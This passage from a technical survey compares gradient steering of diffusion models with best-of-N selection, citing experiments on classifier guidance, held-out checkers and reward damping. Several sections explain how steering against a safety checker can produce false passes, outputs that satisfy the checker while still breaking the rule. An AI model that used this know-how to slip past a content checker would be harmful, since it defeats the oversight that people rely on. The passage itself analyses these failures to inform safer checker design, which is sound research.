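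Real classifiers don't have ripples that someone designed to cause trouble, and the main result of Sahu and colleagues is that enough smoothness rules them out. They require limits on how steep and how curved the classifier's log-probability is. The true probabilities in a diffusion model meet these limits, because the noise that the model works with smooths them. If the classifier meets them too and its KL divergence from the true probabilities is ε², its guidance error is at most about

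d · ε

where d is the number of inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms. Accuracy and gradient quality then improve together, although slowly. A hundredfold cut in KL divergence guarantees only a tenfold cut in guidance error, and they prove that no better rate is possible in general.

Sahu and colleagues also compared two small networks that classified noisy handwritten digits almost equally well, with accuracies of 86.7% and 86.1%. The networks differed only in their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had sharp corners in the other. When each network steered a digit generator, a held-out checker recognised more of the digits made with the smooth network. The experiment used one small data set, and Sahu and colleagues warn that some of their conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. But the result suggests that a developer choosing a checker for steering should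 test its smoothness as well as its accuracy.

A checker's training affects its smoothness. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared a classifier trained on noisy images with an off-the-shelf one trained on clean images. They started from a random background and took 1,000 steps along each classifier's gradient, without a generator. The noise-trained classifier produced recognisable features of the target bird, and the off-the-shelf one did not. They attribute the difference to averaging over noise, which limits how steep a loss can be. If the loss never exceeds C and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged loss has a slope of at most about 0.8 · C/σ. For C = 1, the limit is 0.8 at σ = 1 but 80 at σ = 0.01, so this protection weakens as the noise shrinks towards the end of generation.

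Although gradients can be almost anything, those of trained networks often highlight the object in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier implicitly learns something about what natural images of each class look like, and that its gradients reflect this. When they trained a network to match the distribution of natural images more closely, its gradients became more informative, although its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Real checkers' gradients usually carry some information about the true norm, so the claim that they lead to errors "as readily" as to compliance is too strong in general. But a checker's accuracy is a poor guide to how much information its gradients carry.

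Even the guarantee for smooth classifiers is an average over natural data, and it weakens as steering gets stronger. Sahu and colleagues' bound on the error of the final outputs multiplies the guidance error by a factor of s²/Pˢ, where s is the steering strength and P is the share of the data with the wanted label. For a label that applies to 10% of the data, this factor is 10 at s = 1 and 9,000 at s = 3. These are worst-case figures, but small errors in the gradient do matter more the further a system follows it.

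### Following the gradient reaches errors that sampling almost never meets

A simplified example shows how far each method can go. Suppose an output is a list of 4,096 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the checker's score is the output's position along one fixed direction. Ordinary outputs' scores then also follow a standard normal distribution. A typical output has a length of about √4,096 = 64.

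Best-of-64 returns an output whose score is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and by the formula for best-of-N the KL divergence is at most 3.17 nats, with equality here because the outputs are continuous. Steering instead adds a fixed amount δ in the checker's direction to every output. This raises every score by δ and gives exactly the tilted distribution with steering strength s = δ. The cost is

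KL = δ²/2

so 3.17 nats pays for a shift of √(2 × 3.17), or 2.52. At equal divergence, steering gains slightly more than selection, as expected of the tilted distribution.

Suppose the steering system takes a longer step of 6.4, a tenth of a typical output's length. The KL divergence from ordinary outputs is then 6.4²/2, or about 20.5 nats. Only about one ordinary output in 13 billion scores that high, so no practical number of drafts would find one, but steering reaches that score with a single addition. The gain from steering grows in proportion to the step, whereas doubling the gain of best-of-64 would take hundreds of thousands of drafts.

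Nothing has gone wrong in the example so far because the checker has made no errors. Now suppose its score tracks the true norm perfectly up to 4 standard deviations, but every output beyond that is a false pass. Only about one ordinary output in 32,000 is beyond 4 standard deviations, so a test on 1,000 outputs would probably include none.

| Method | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Share of outputs that are false passes |
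|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draft | 0 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Best-of-64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 0.2% |
| Gradient shift of 2.52 | 2.52 | 3.17 | 7% |
| Gradient shift of 6.4 | 6.40 | 20.5 | 99% |

The main danger in this model is that steering can shift outputs a long way with little compute. A designer who keeps the shift small avoids most of the false passes. At equal divergence, steering and best-of-64 have nearly the same average score, but steering still has a false-pass rate of 7%, compared with 0.2% for best-of-64, because steered outputs keep their full spread around the new average while the winners of best-of-64 cluster tightly. Steering also has no limit on how much more likely it can make an output, whereas best-of-64 can make one at most 64 times as likely as before.

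Experiments with image classifiers also show a large gap between random and directed search. In one example from Ford and colleagues, random noise had to move a picture of a panda a distance of about 31.4 before a network misclassified it as a miniature poodle even 0.1% of the time. A search along the gradient found the same error at a distance of 0.189. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether random noise could replace directed search during training. A network that misclassified 89.4% of gradient-made examples still misclassified at least 86% after training with random noise of the same size, because the noise had hardly ever hit the errors that the gradient finds. Training on gradient-made examples brought the rate down to 17.9%.

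### The generator does not undo the move

The generator's term in the gradient of ln q opposes the checker's push by pulling the output back towards ordinary outputs. In the example with 4,096 numbers, the pull along the checker's direction equals the distance already travelled that way. The checker's push has constant strength s, so the two balance at a distance of s. If the output moves further out, the generator's pull brings it back to that distance.

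This is a good objection to the premise as stated, but the designer still sets the balance between the generator's term and the checker's. Even exact sampling from the tilted distribution returns false passes when s is large. The generator's term measures only how ordinary the output is, so it can't distinguish a push towards a false pass from a push towards real compliance.

Shen and colleagues give an example of a generator failing to undo misleading changes caused by a classifier's gradients. They steered an image generator towards the class "indigo bird" with an off-the-shelf classifier, and compared the classifier's loss at each step with its loss on 100 real photographs of the class. In one run, the loss fell to a low level even though the generator failed to produce the bird. If the generator had undone the misleading changes, the loss should have stayed high. Shen and colleagues attribute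 the failure to the classifier's adversarial gradients, so a smoother classifier might have avoided it.

The generator can also distort a correct gradient. Many methods score the generator's prediction of the finished output, then work backwards through the generator to find how to change the unfinished one. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, examined this backward step in a model that generates DNA sequences. The prediction was between 10,000 and 100,000 times more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, which made the resulting gradients numerically unstable. They got higher rewards by skipping the step and correcting the prediction directly. Some bad steering may therefore come from passing the gradient back through the generator rather than from the checker.

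### Gradients estimated from queries

The strongest objection to this argument is that a system can get a gradient without a backward pass. It can score an output, change one of the output's numbers slightly, score it again, and divide the difference in scores by the size of the change. In the example above, doing this for each number in turn takes 4,097 queries and gives the exact gradient. The system can then take the same step of 6.4. Restricting a system to queries therefore protects much less than the figure of one in 13 billion suggests, at least when the system can make small changes to the output or to whatever produces it.

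Some methods are hard to classify as gradient-based or query-only. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) describes a system that uses a classifier's probabilities during image generation without computing the classifier's gradient. At each step, the system estimates the finished image and checks the probability of the wanted class. If the probability is below a threshold, it steers the image away from the wrong class, adjusting the strength as it goes. Dou and colleagues' method uses the reward's gradient where one exists and otherwise weights sampled outputs by their scores, a technique from reinforcement learning.

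*Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a gradient from only a few comparisons. An image generator starts from a list of random numbers, its initial noise, and different noise gives a different image. The method makes three neighbours of the current noise, each about 26 degrees away, generates an image from each and scores the images with a reward model. It adds up the directions from the current noise to the three neighbours, weighting each by how much higher or lower its image scored than the one from the current noise. The method combines this sum, a surrogate gradient, with some fresh randomness to choose the next round of neighbours.

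They compared this with best-of-N on FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, giving each method enough computation for about twenty complete images. The reward model was ImageReward, which predicts human ratings. Its average score was 0.92 for unselected images, 1.32 for best-of-N and 1.47 for the surrogate gradient. The search did not use GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right numbers, colours and places. The GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.71 with best-of-N and to 0.75 with the surrogate gradient. At this budget, following an estimated gradient improved the images more than selection did, by an independent measure.

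The gains still depended somewhat on the checker. When Dai and colleagues searched with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its description, the CLIP score rose to 0.318, compared with 0.296 when they searched with ImageReward. But the CLIP search raised the ImageReward score to only 1.25, less than best-of-N had achieved by selecting on ImageReward directly. Each search did best on the checker that guided it, which is consistent with mild exploitation, although both searches produced images that scored higher than unselected ones on both checkers.

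Two features of the method may have limited the damage. First, it intervenes only at the start and at six later steps. When Dai and colleagues made it intervene at every step with the same computing budget, the ImageReward score fell to 1.41, slightly below the 1.42 they got from adjusting the initial noise alone. They think that changes at sensitive early stages disrupt the image's overall structure, and the generator evidently did not repair this. Second, the method keeps the noise at its normal length, so the generator receives input of a familiar size. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because a large shift can barely change the length. In the example with 4,096 numbers, a shift of 6.4 changes the typical length only from 64.0 to 64.3, which is within the ordinary variation of about 0.7.

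A backward pass mostly adds efficiency. It gives all 4,096 components of the gradient at once, whereas three comparisons in random directions typically capture less than 3% of the gradient's length. A system with few queries therefore raises its score slowly, and the number of queries limits how far the score can rise. But once a score influences what the system tries next, the ceiling that protects best-of-N no longer applies, whether or not the system uses a backward pass.

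## Classifier guidance in image generation

Much of the evidence about gradient steering comes from image diffusion models with classifier guidance. In most experiments, the classifier recognises objects such as dog breeds, and the true norm is that the picture shows the requested object.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, developers take a real image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

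x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from 1, where the image is clean, to 0, where only noise remains. The model receives x_t and the step number t, and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and works backwards, often over 250 steps. At each step, it uses the predicted noise to calculate an average μ for the next, slightly cleaner image, then draws that image at random from a bell curve around μ with variance σ².

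The generator's term for steering also comes from the predicted noise. Divided by −√(1 − a_t), the predicted noise estimates the gradient of ln p(x_t), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The diffusion literature calls this gradient the model's score, which is unrelated to the score a checker gives.

### Deriving guidance from Bayes' rule

Let y be the wanted label and c(y | x_t) the probability that the classifier gives it. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of noisy images with that label:

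p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · c(y | x_t) / p(y)

Since p(y) does not depend on the image, it drops out of the gradient, just as Z did. Classifier guidance multiplies the classifier's term by the steering strength s:

guided gradient = gradient of ln p(x_t) + s × gradient of ln c(y | x_t)

This is the general steering formula with ln c as the checker's score, and the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) · c(y | x)^s. At s = 1, exact sampling with a perfect classifier would produce exactly the images with label y. If the classifier assigns label y a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.45 for another, the tilt doubles the first image's share relative to the second at s = 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 at s = 10.

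Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used this formula in the sampling procedure that later studies take as their baseline. At each step, the generator computes μ and σ² for the next image, and the classifier computes g, the gradient of ln c. The system then draws the next image from a bell curve with the same variance and a new average:

μ + s · σ² · g

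The derivation treats ln c as a straight line over the short distance of one step. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line moves the curve's centre without changing its width.

Suppose one pixel has μ = 0.300, σ = 0.02 and g = 5. The new average is 0.302 at s = 1, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 0.320 at s = 10, a shift of one standard deviation. The generator starts the next step from the shifted image and has no record of which part of it came from the classifier.

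The tilted distribution only roughly describes strong guidance. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that, when s is not 1, the guided gradients do not generally correspond to any valid probability distribution.

The classifier also has to work on x_t, not just on finished images. In the early steps x_t is almost entirely noise. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs has never been given such input, so its gradient may have little to do with the label. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on images with the same mixtures of noise that the generator handles. Theoretical work by Sahu and colleagues supports this choice. Their bound on the error of the final images depends on the classifier's errors averaged over all noise levels, so accuracy on clean images alone guarantees very little.

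### What a higher steering strength does

Researchers usually judge guided images by comparing them with real ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far apart the two sets are in the features computed by Inception, an image classifier, so lower is better. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, measures fidelity. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, measures diversity.

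Dhariwal and Nichol tested several steering strengths on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used one generator trained without labels and another that already received the label as input.

| Generator | Steering strength s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 0 | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
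| With labels | 0 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Strong guidance made individual images more realistic but reduced variety across the set. Because FID depends on both realism and variety, the generator trained with class labels had its best FID at an intermediate guidance strength.

When the generator without labels ran at s = 1, the classifier gave its final images a probability of about 50% for the requested class, but Dhariwal and Nichol could see that the images did not show it. At s = 10 the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the images did show the class, a corgi in their example. If the gradient had led mainly to false passes, raising the strength should have increased the probability without producing corgis. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the strength tenfold without getting adversarial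 examples, although they had no held-out checker to confirm it.

If the classes are equally common, a generator without labels produces a corgi in about 1 of every 1,000 outputs, so best-of-64 selection would usually have no corgi to choose.

*Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (Dinh, Liu and Xu, 2023) attributes the loss of diversity to the fact that a classifier's probabilities add up to one. Raising the probability of one class lowers those of related classes, so guidance suppresses the features they share. Guided pictures of Brittany spaniels mostly showed the dog's face from the front, without the poses and backgrounds of real photographs. Dinh, Liu and Xu also found badly formed cats, leopards and tigers to which the classifier gave probabilities between 0.73 and 0.96. As a remedy, they mix in the gradients of related classes during the early steps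 and gradually shift the weight to the requested class.

### The objection that guidance is an attack

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) points out that classifier guidance looks like an adversarial attack. Both change an image step by step along a classifier's gradient until the classifier gives the desired label. Guidance might therefore improve FID only because it is adversarial against classifiers like Inception. The same doubt applies to the Inception score, which is higher when Inception classifies each image confidently and the set covers many classes.

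The guiding classifier and Inception are different networks, so the objection assumes that changes which fool one also affect the other. If they do, the usual quality metrics overrate guided images and can't show whether the images are really better.

Ho and Salimans tested whether the metrics could improve without any classifier gradient. In their method, classifier-free guidance, a single generator learns to predict noise both with and without the label, because developers hide the label in a random share of the training examples. They tried shares of 10%, 20% and 50%, and the two smaller ones worked better. During generation, the system makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

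ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, y) − w · ε(x_t)

Here ε(x_t, y) is the prediction with the label, ε(x_t) is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the system uses only the prediction with the label. A positive w exaggerates the difference the label makes.

Classifier-free guidance comes from Bayes' rule. If the generator's predictions with and without the label y were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of ln p(y | x_t), the log-probability that an ideal classifier would assign to y. Real networks' predictions are not exact, and their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans conclude that following this difference cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier.

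On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, Ho and Salimans's classifier-free guidance gave an FID of 2.43 at w = 0.3, compared with 7.27 without guidance and 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance. Their method runs the generator twice per step, so Ho and Salimans note that a fair comparison for speed gives it half as many steps, and its FID was then slightly worse than 2.97. At w = 4 the Inception score rose from 82 to 421 while FID worsened to 21.53, the same trade-off that a classifier's gradient produces.

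Guidance can improve the Inception score without a classifier, so a better score is not evidence of an attack. The saturated colours of strongly guided images aren't evidence of one either, because they also appeared with classifier-free guidance. But the experiment doesn't rule out an attack in classifier guidance, because two methods can get similar metrics for different reasons.

Classifier-free guidance also can't replace a separate norm checker. The generator has to learn the label during training, so a new rule means retraining it. With a separate checker, developers can add a rule later and use labelled violations that weren't in the generator's training data. Kawar and colleagues add that a classifier can steer towards several labels at once, whereas classifier-free guidance would need training on every combination. The generator's two predictions also aren't an independent check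 of the finished image, which a system needs to block violations.

### A test with held-out classifiers

A more direct way to look for exploitation is to test the guided images with a classifier that wasn't used for guidance. *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (Dinh, Liu and Xu, 2024) did this for images guided by Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier. One held-out classifier had the same architecture and performance as the guide but different weights. The other was ResNet-152, a standard network for ordinary photographs.

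The guide recognised the requested class in 90.8% of the images, the matched classifier in 62.5% and ResNet-152 in 34.2%. In at least 28% of the images, therefore, the guide recognised the class but the matched classifier did not. This is good evidence that guidance exploits the particular classifier it uses, even a noise-trained one. The gap to ResNet-152 is harder to interpret because that network differs from the guide in several ways.

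The images still contained some information about their intended classes, since guessing among 1,000 classes would succeed only 0.1% of the time. Generating many images and choosing the one the guide scores highest would also create some gap between the guide's scores and those of a held-out classifier. The experiment did not compare steering with this kind of selection, so we can't tell from it how much worse steering is.

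The timing of the two losses suggests how the gap arises. The guide's loss had settled by about halfway through generation, while the matched classifier's loss stayed high until near the end. When Dinh and colleagues guided at every step, their goldfish pictures emphasised orange and neglected other details. Guiding at only 35 steps gave visibly better fish. Dai and colleagues' search with estimated gradients also worked better with fewer interventions.

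### Adversarially trained classifiers

If the guide's gradients are the problem, a guide that resists adversarial examples should help. Kawar and colleagues trained such a classifier on ImageNet. They added noise to each training image, then altered it by following the classifier's gradient to make the classifier mislabel it. They took up to seven small steps, with a limit of 0.5 on the total distance, and stopped as soon as the label was wrong. They then trained the classifier to give the altered image its correct label.

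They argue that this also rules out the manipulation in the proof about arbitrary gradients. That does not follow, because the attack uses the gradient of the loss, which the manipulation leaves unchanged. The training does penalise a classifier whose classification changes after a small, well-chosen alteration to its input, which seems a better reason to expect improvement.

They compared the new classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's, using the same generator with labels and each classifier's best strength.

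| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier, s = 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, s = 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The lower recall comes from the higher guidance strength, because at equal strengths of 1, 2 and 4, the adversarially trained classifier gave both higher precision and higher recall. But the ordinary noise-trained classifier already achieved 96% of the total improvement in FID.

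Because the metrics were in doubt, Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same label and random seed, and raters were asked which was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. This is the best evidence in the experiment, because a classifier's gradient cannot distort human ratings in the way Ho and Salimans feared. It shows a modest advantage for the adversarially trained classifier, though in a handful of cases the ordinary one gave better lighting or focus.

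### Ordinary classifiers on noisy images

Training a noise-robust classifier for every rule takes substantial resources, so many systems steer with classifiers trained only on clean images. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured how such classifiers perform on noisy images. They trained two copies of a small network to recognise whether a face was labelled female, one on clean images and one on images with the generator's noise added. The clean-trained copy fell to chance accuracy before the noise reached level 100 of 400.

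The clean-trained classifier's gradients were also unstable. Vaeth and colleagues took the same image at two neighbouring noise levels and divided the change in the gradient by the distance between the two images. This ratio was much larger for the clean-trained classifier, so successive guidance steps can pull the image in conflicting directions. Guidance with this classifier, without any correction, pushed the images so far off course that the generator could not bring them back.

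A common fix is to give the classifier an estimate of the finished image. Rearranging the noise formula gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. The estimate is crude in the early steps, because the formula multiplies any error in ε̂ by √((1 − a_t)/a_t), which is 1.7 at a_t = 0.25 and about 10 at a_t = 0.01. It still restored most of the classifier's accuracy and made its gradients steadier. The cost is extra memory, since the backward pass now has to go through the generator too.

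Vaeth and colleagues used a moving average to steady the gradients further. At each step, it keeps 99% of the previous direction and adds 1% of the new gradient. The average starts from zero, so a constant gradient has 10% of its full effect after 10 steps and 63% after 100. This also keeps guidance weak at the start, when the estimates are least reliable.

On small face pictures, the combination gave an FID of 13.9 against real photographs of women, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved. On synthetic pictures of sports balls, it raised the share that the guiding classifier recognised as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1%, and cut the FID against real baseball pictures in the data set from 155 to 18.5. The FID figures are more independent evidence because the recognition rate came from the same classifier that guided the generation.

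The estimate of the finished image probably matters more than the averaging. In *GradCheck* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, a related stabiliser alone barely changed the results of a clean-trained classifier. The paper reports that the two fixes together raised accuracy to almost 86% and lowered FID to about 24, better than the FID of an unmodified noise-trained classifier.

An ordinary classifier can also compete with a noise-trained one on ImageNet. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) compared an off-the-shelf ResNet, working on estimates of the finished image, with Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier. The ResNet had an FID of 7.17 and the noise-trained classifier 8.27 (lower is better). Using the ResNet for most of the process and the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 steps gave 6.94.

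These results seem to conflict with the generator-free test by Shen and colleagues, in which a noise-trained classifier and an adversarially trained one both produced recognisable birds but an off-the-shelf one did not. That test removed the generator's contribution and relied on looking at pictures from two classes, cockerel and goldfinch. It shows what the gradients contain but doesn't predict how well a complete system will work. Even so, Shen and colleagues' failure to produce the indigo bird shows that using an estimate of the finished image does not always prevent misleading guidance.

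Shen and colleagues also improved an off-the-shelf classifier's gradients without retraining it. They made ten randomly altered copies of the estimated image, for example by shifting, resizing or recolouring it, and averaged the gradients across the copies. An adversarial change that depends on exact pixel values is less likely to work on all ten. With this method, the colour and shape of the target bird began to appear.

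Shen and colleagues combined this averaging with an adaptive step size and tested it on text descriptions, steering with a small version of CLIP and judging with a larger one. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier methods. The gain therefore extends beyond the model used for steering, although the two versions of CLIP may share some errors. None of the methods reliably followed instructions such as "left to" or "below". Shen and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, and a checker's gradients can't steer the generator toward a distinction that the checker doesn't detect.

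### From object classes to safety rules

A safety checker differs from these classifiers in ways that affect both the need for guidance and its risks. None of these experiments compared guidance with selection using the same classifier. In the face data, 58.3% of the pictures have Vaeth and colleagues' target label, so if the generator keeps that proportion, generating faces until one passes takes fewer than two attempts on average. For the baseballs, it takes between three and four. Many safety rules are more like the face label than the corgi because most ordinary outputs comply, so the main argument for steering is weak in those cases. It is stronger when the user asks for something that the generator can rarely depict acceptably.

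Steering is also safer in theory when the label covers more of the data. In Sahu and colleagues' bound, the factor at s = 3 falls from 9,000 for a label that covers 10% of the data to about 12 for one that covers 90%.

The size of the push also depends on the checker's verdict. For a checker with two labels, "complies" and "violates", let h be the difference between their raw scores. The derivative then works out as

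gradient of ln c = (1 − c) × gradient of h

When the checker gives an image a 99% probability of compliance, guidance pushes it at only 1% of full strength. Guidance therefore leaves most compliant images nearly unchanged, along with noncompliant images that the checker passes with high confidence. It mainly moves images that the checker rejects, and it can move them into either real compliance or a false pass.

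The usual metrics would not detect this. FID, precision and recall measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, and an image can look natural while breaking a content policy. Kawar and colleagues' improvement in FID is evidence that the pictures are better, but it doesn't show that fewer of them would violate a policy. Their human survey would be easier to adapt for that purpose, if the raters judged the images against the policy.

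Errors may also be harder to notice than a misshapen leopard. When Vaeth and colleagues applied their method to larger portraits, the guiding classifier classified more than 99% of them as female, and they observed that male faces had changed slightly towards the features the classifier associates with women. A high pass rate could therefore come from superficial changes. If the checker enforced a safety rule, similar changes might remove the cues it relies on but leave the prohibited content in place.

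Noise can also hide violations until late in generation. The outline of a dog appears fairly early, but a violation may depend on a small object or a few written words that appear only near the end. Even a safety checker trained on noisy images would then be unreliable in the early steps, when guidance most affects the overall image. Guiding later would let the checker work from a clearer image, but would leave the generator fewer steps to repair any damage from the gradient.

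## Outputs that leave the range of natural data

A gradient can push an output off the manifold, the thin region of possible outputs where nearly all natural data fall. Photographs, for example, are a minute fraction of all possible lists of pixel values, most of which look like static. A checker learns from examples in or near the manifold, so its training gives little assurance about its scores elsewhere.

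An output is off-manifold if it falls outside the smallest region that contains 99.9% of natural outputs. The 99.9% is a convention, and a higher figure would enlarge the region. The definition also applies to a language model's hidden states, with the states of ordinary use in place of natural outputs, and to text that stops reading naturally.

Leaving the manifold is different from breaking the rule or ignoring the request. The reply about what "many people with your symptoms" do reads naturally but is still a false pass. If a user asks for a picture of a fly and gets a meadow, the image is natural and breaks no rule. It is well inside the range of photographs but far outside what the generator normally produces for the word "fly". Studies of image generators often use the generator's normal output for a prompt as their reference, so their measures of drift count missing flies and strange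 textures together.

### A checker that is right about natural data

Suppose an output consists of two independent numbers, a and b, which both follow bell curves around zero. The standard deviation of a is 1, and that of b is 0.01. The true norm depends only on a, where higher is better, and b is irrelevant. Natural outputs then fill a very narrow ellipse, and an output is off-manifold if

√(a² + (100b)²) > 3.72

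The factor of 100 expresses b in its own standard deviations.

The checker's score is a + 10b. The learned weight on b is large and mistaken, but b varies so little among natural outputs that the score's correlation with a is still 0.995. The checker would therefore get an excellent result on an ordinary accuracy test.

Best-of-64 gets good results from it. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the winner is again 2.34 standard deviations above the mean on average. That raises a by 2.33 and b by 0.23, each measured in its own standard deviations. Selection can't push b far because no draft has an extreme b.

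The gradient of the score is (1, 10), which has length √101, or about 10.05. A step of length 1 along it raises the score by 10.05. The step improves a by only 1/10.05, or about 0.1, but changes b by 10/10.05, which is 99.5 standard deviations. Even if the system stops when the score has risen as much as it does under best-of-64, b is still 23 standard deviations from where it started, and a has improved by only 0.02.

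| Method | Rise in score | Change in a (standard deviations) | Change in b (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 2.35 | 2.33 | 0.23 | 3.17 |
| Raw gradient, step of 0.23 | 2.35 | 0.02 | 23 | 270 |
| Raw gradient, step of 1 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 99.5 | 4,950 |
| Exact tilting, s = 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.33 | 0.23 | 2.7 |
| Exact tilting, s = 9.95 | 10.05 | 9.95 | 1.0 | 50 |

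### What exact tilting does with the same gradient

The last two rows use the same checker and the same gradient, yet b barely moves. The difference is the generator's pull back towards ordinary outputs, which for a bell curve equals the distance from the average divided by the variance. The variance of b is 0.0001, so the pull on b is extremely stiff. Setting push and pull equal gives

s − a = 0, so a = s

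10s − b/0.0001 = 0, so b = 0.001s

At s = 1, b therefore moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, although its component of the gradient is ten times larger than that of a. In general, for bell-curve data and a straight-line score, tilting shifts the average output by

s · Σ · g

where g is the checker's gradient and Σ is the covariance of the data, the table of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ shrinks the push in directions where natural outputs hardly differ. Exact tilting can still leave the natural region if s is large enough, as the last row shows, but here it leaves in the direction that the true norm favours.

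A diffusion model never computes Σ, but passing the checker's gradient back through the model's prediction of the finished output can have the same effect as using Σ. In an unfinished output made of equal parts data and noise, a slight change to the first number changes the predicted final a by the same amount. A change to the second number changes the predicted final b by only 0.0002 times as much, because the generator treats nearly all of the change as noise. The backward pass therefore turns a push of (1, 10) into one of (1, 0.002). Methods that skip the backward pass because it is unstable, like the one for DNA sequences, lose this protection.

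### Why practical guidance misses the tilted distribution

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, found a problem that remains even when the checker is perfect. Exact guidance needs to know, for each unfinished output x, the value of

h(x) = average of exp(s · score) over all the finished outputs that the generator could still reach from x

The system then follows the gradient of ln h. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a real image generator, so practical methods sample k finished outputs and average over them. Each sample takes a lot of compute, so k is often small. With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the system follows the gradient of s times the score of a single guess.

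Exact guidance starts gently because the outcome is still open early in generation, and later guided steps will have many chances to raise the score. One-sample guidance pushes at full strength from the beginning, so its pushes add up to more than the tilt requires.

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the error for bell-curve data and a score that falls with the squared distance from an ideal point. In any one direction, let v be the variance of the data and let k = s · v. (This k is unrelated to the number of samples.) Exact tilting moves the average output a fraction 2k/(1 + 2k) of the way to the ideal point and divides the variance by 1 + 2k. One-sample guidance multiplies the variance by e^(−2k), which shrinks much faster as k grows. It also moves the average past the ideal point once k exceeds about 0.85.

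| s × variance | Distance covered, exact | Distance covered, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

Extra samples correct this very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using more samples can move the outputs from the one-sample result by at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from 8 samples to 64 raises that limit by only 41%.

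The error depends on the shape of the score. In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) point out that sampling in this way introduces no bias when the data are one-dimensional and normally distributed and the score is linear. They also tested an alternative, REINFORCE, which weights sampled outputs by the exponential of their scores and differentiates only the generator's probabilities. REINFORCE needs no gradient from the checker, but it was heavily biased in the same case. A system can therefore fail to sample from the tilted distribution whether or not it differentiates the checker.

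Takakura and colleagues respond by choosing a different target. At each step, their method follows the direction that raises the expected score fastest, which is also the direction of one-sample guidance on average. They therefore set out to estimate the same push that Dandapanthula and Boffi want to correct, apart from its scale. They report better results than existing methods, but a developer who adopts their target gives up the tilted distribution, which guarantees the highest score for a given amount of movement.

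### Reward damping and missing content

Dandapanthula and Boffi's remedy, reward damping, weakens the early pushes. Let t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished output. The method replaces the constant strength s with

s_t = s / (1 + 2s · v_t), where v_t = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the data and v_t is the remaining variance of the finished output, given its current state. With s = 1 and σ = 1, the strength starts at one third, reaches one half midway and ends at 1. Lowering s throughout would not have the same effect. The correction is exact when the data follow a bell curve with equal variance in every direction and the score is a squared distance. For real images, the developer tunes σ by trial and error, but the method adds no computation.

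A test on FLUX.1, the image generator from the surrogate-gradient experiment, compared guidance with and without damping. One score was the brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture minus the brightness elsewhere. Undamped guidance raised this score by removing the welder that the prompt had asked for. Another score measured how blue the picture was. Undamped guidance on this score produced flat blue images without the requested artist or candles, and it removed the orange from a fox's fur. With damping, the welder and the artist stayed, the candlelight was warm, and the fox was orange against a blue background.

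Both scores were simple formulas, so the gradient had no learned errors to exploit. Neither formula had a term for the rest of the request, which only the generator could have preserved. This is a good reason to attribute failures in steered images to the sampling method as well as the checker.

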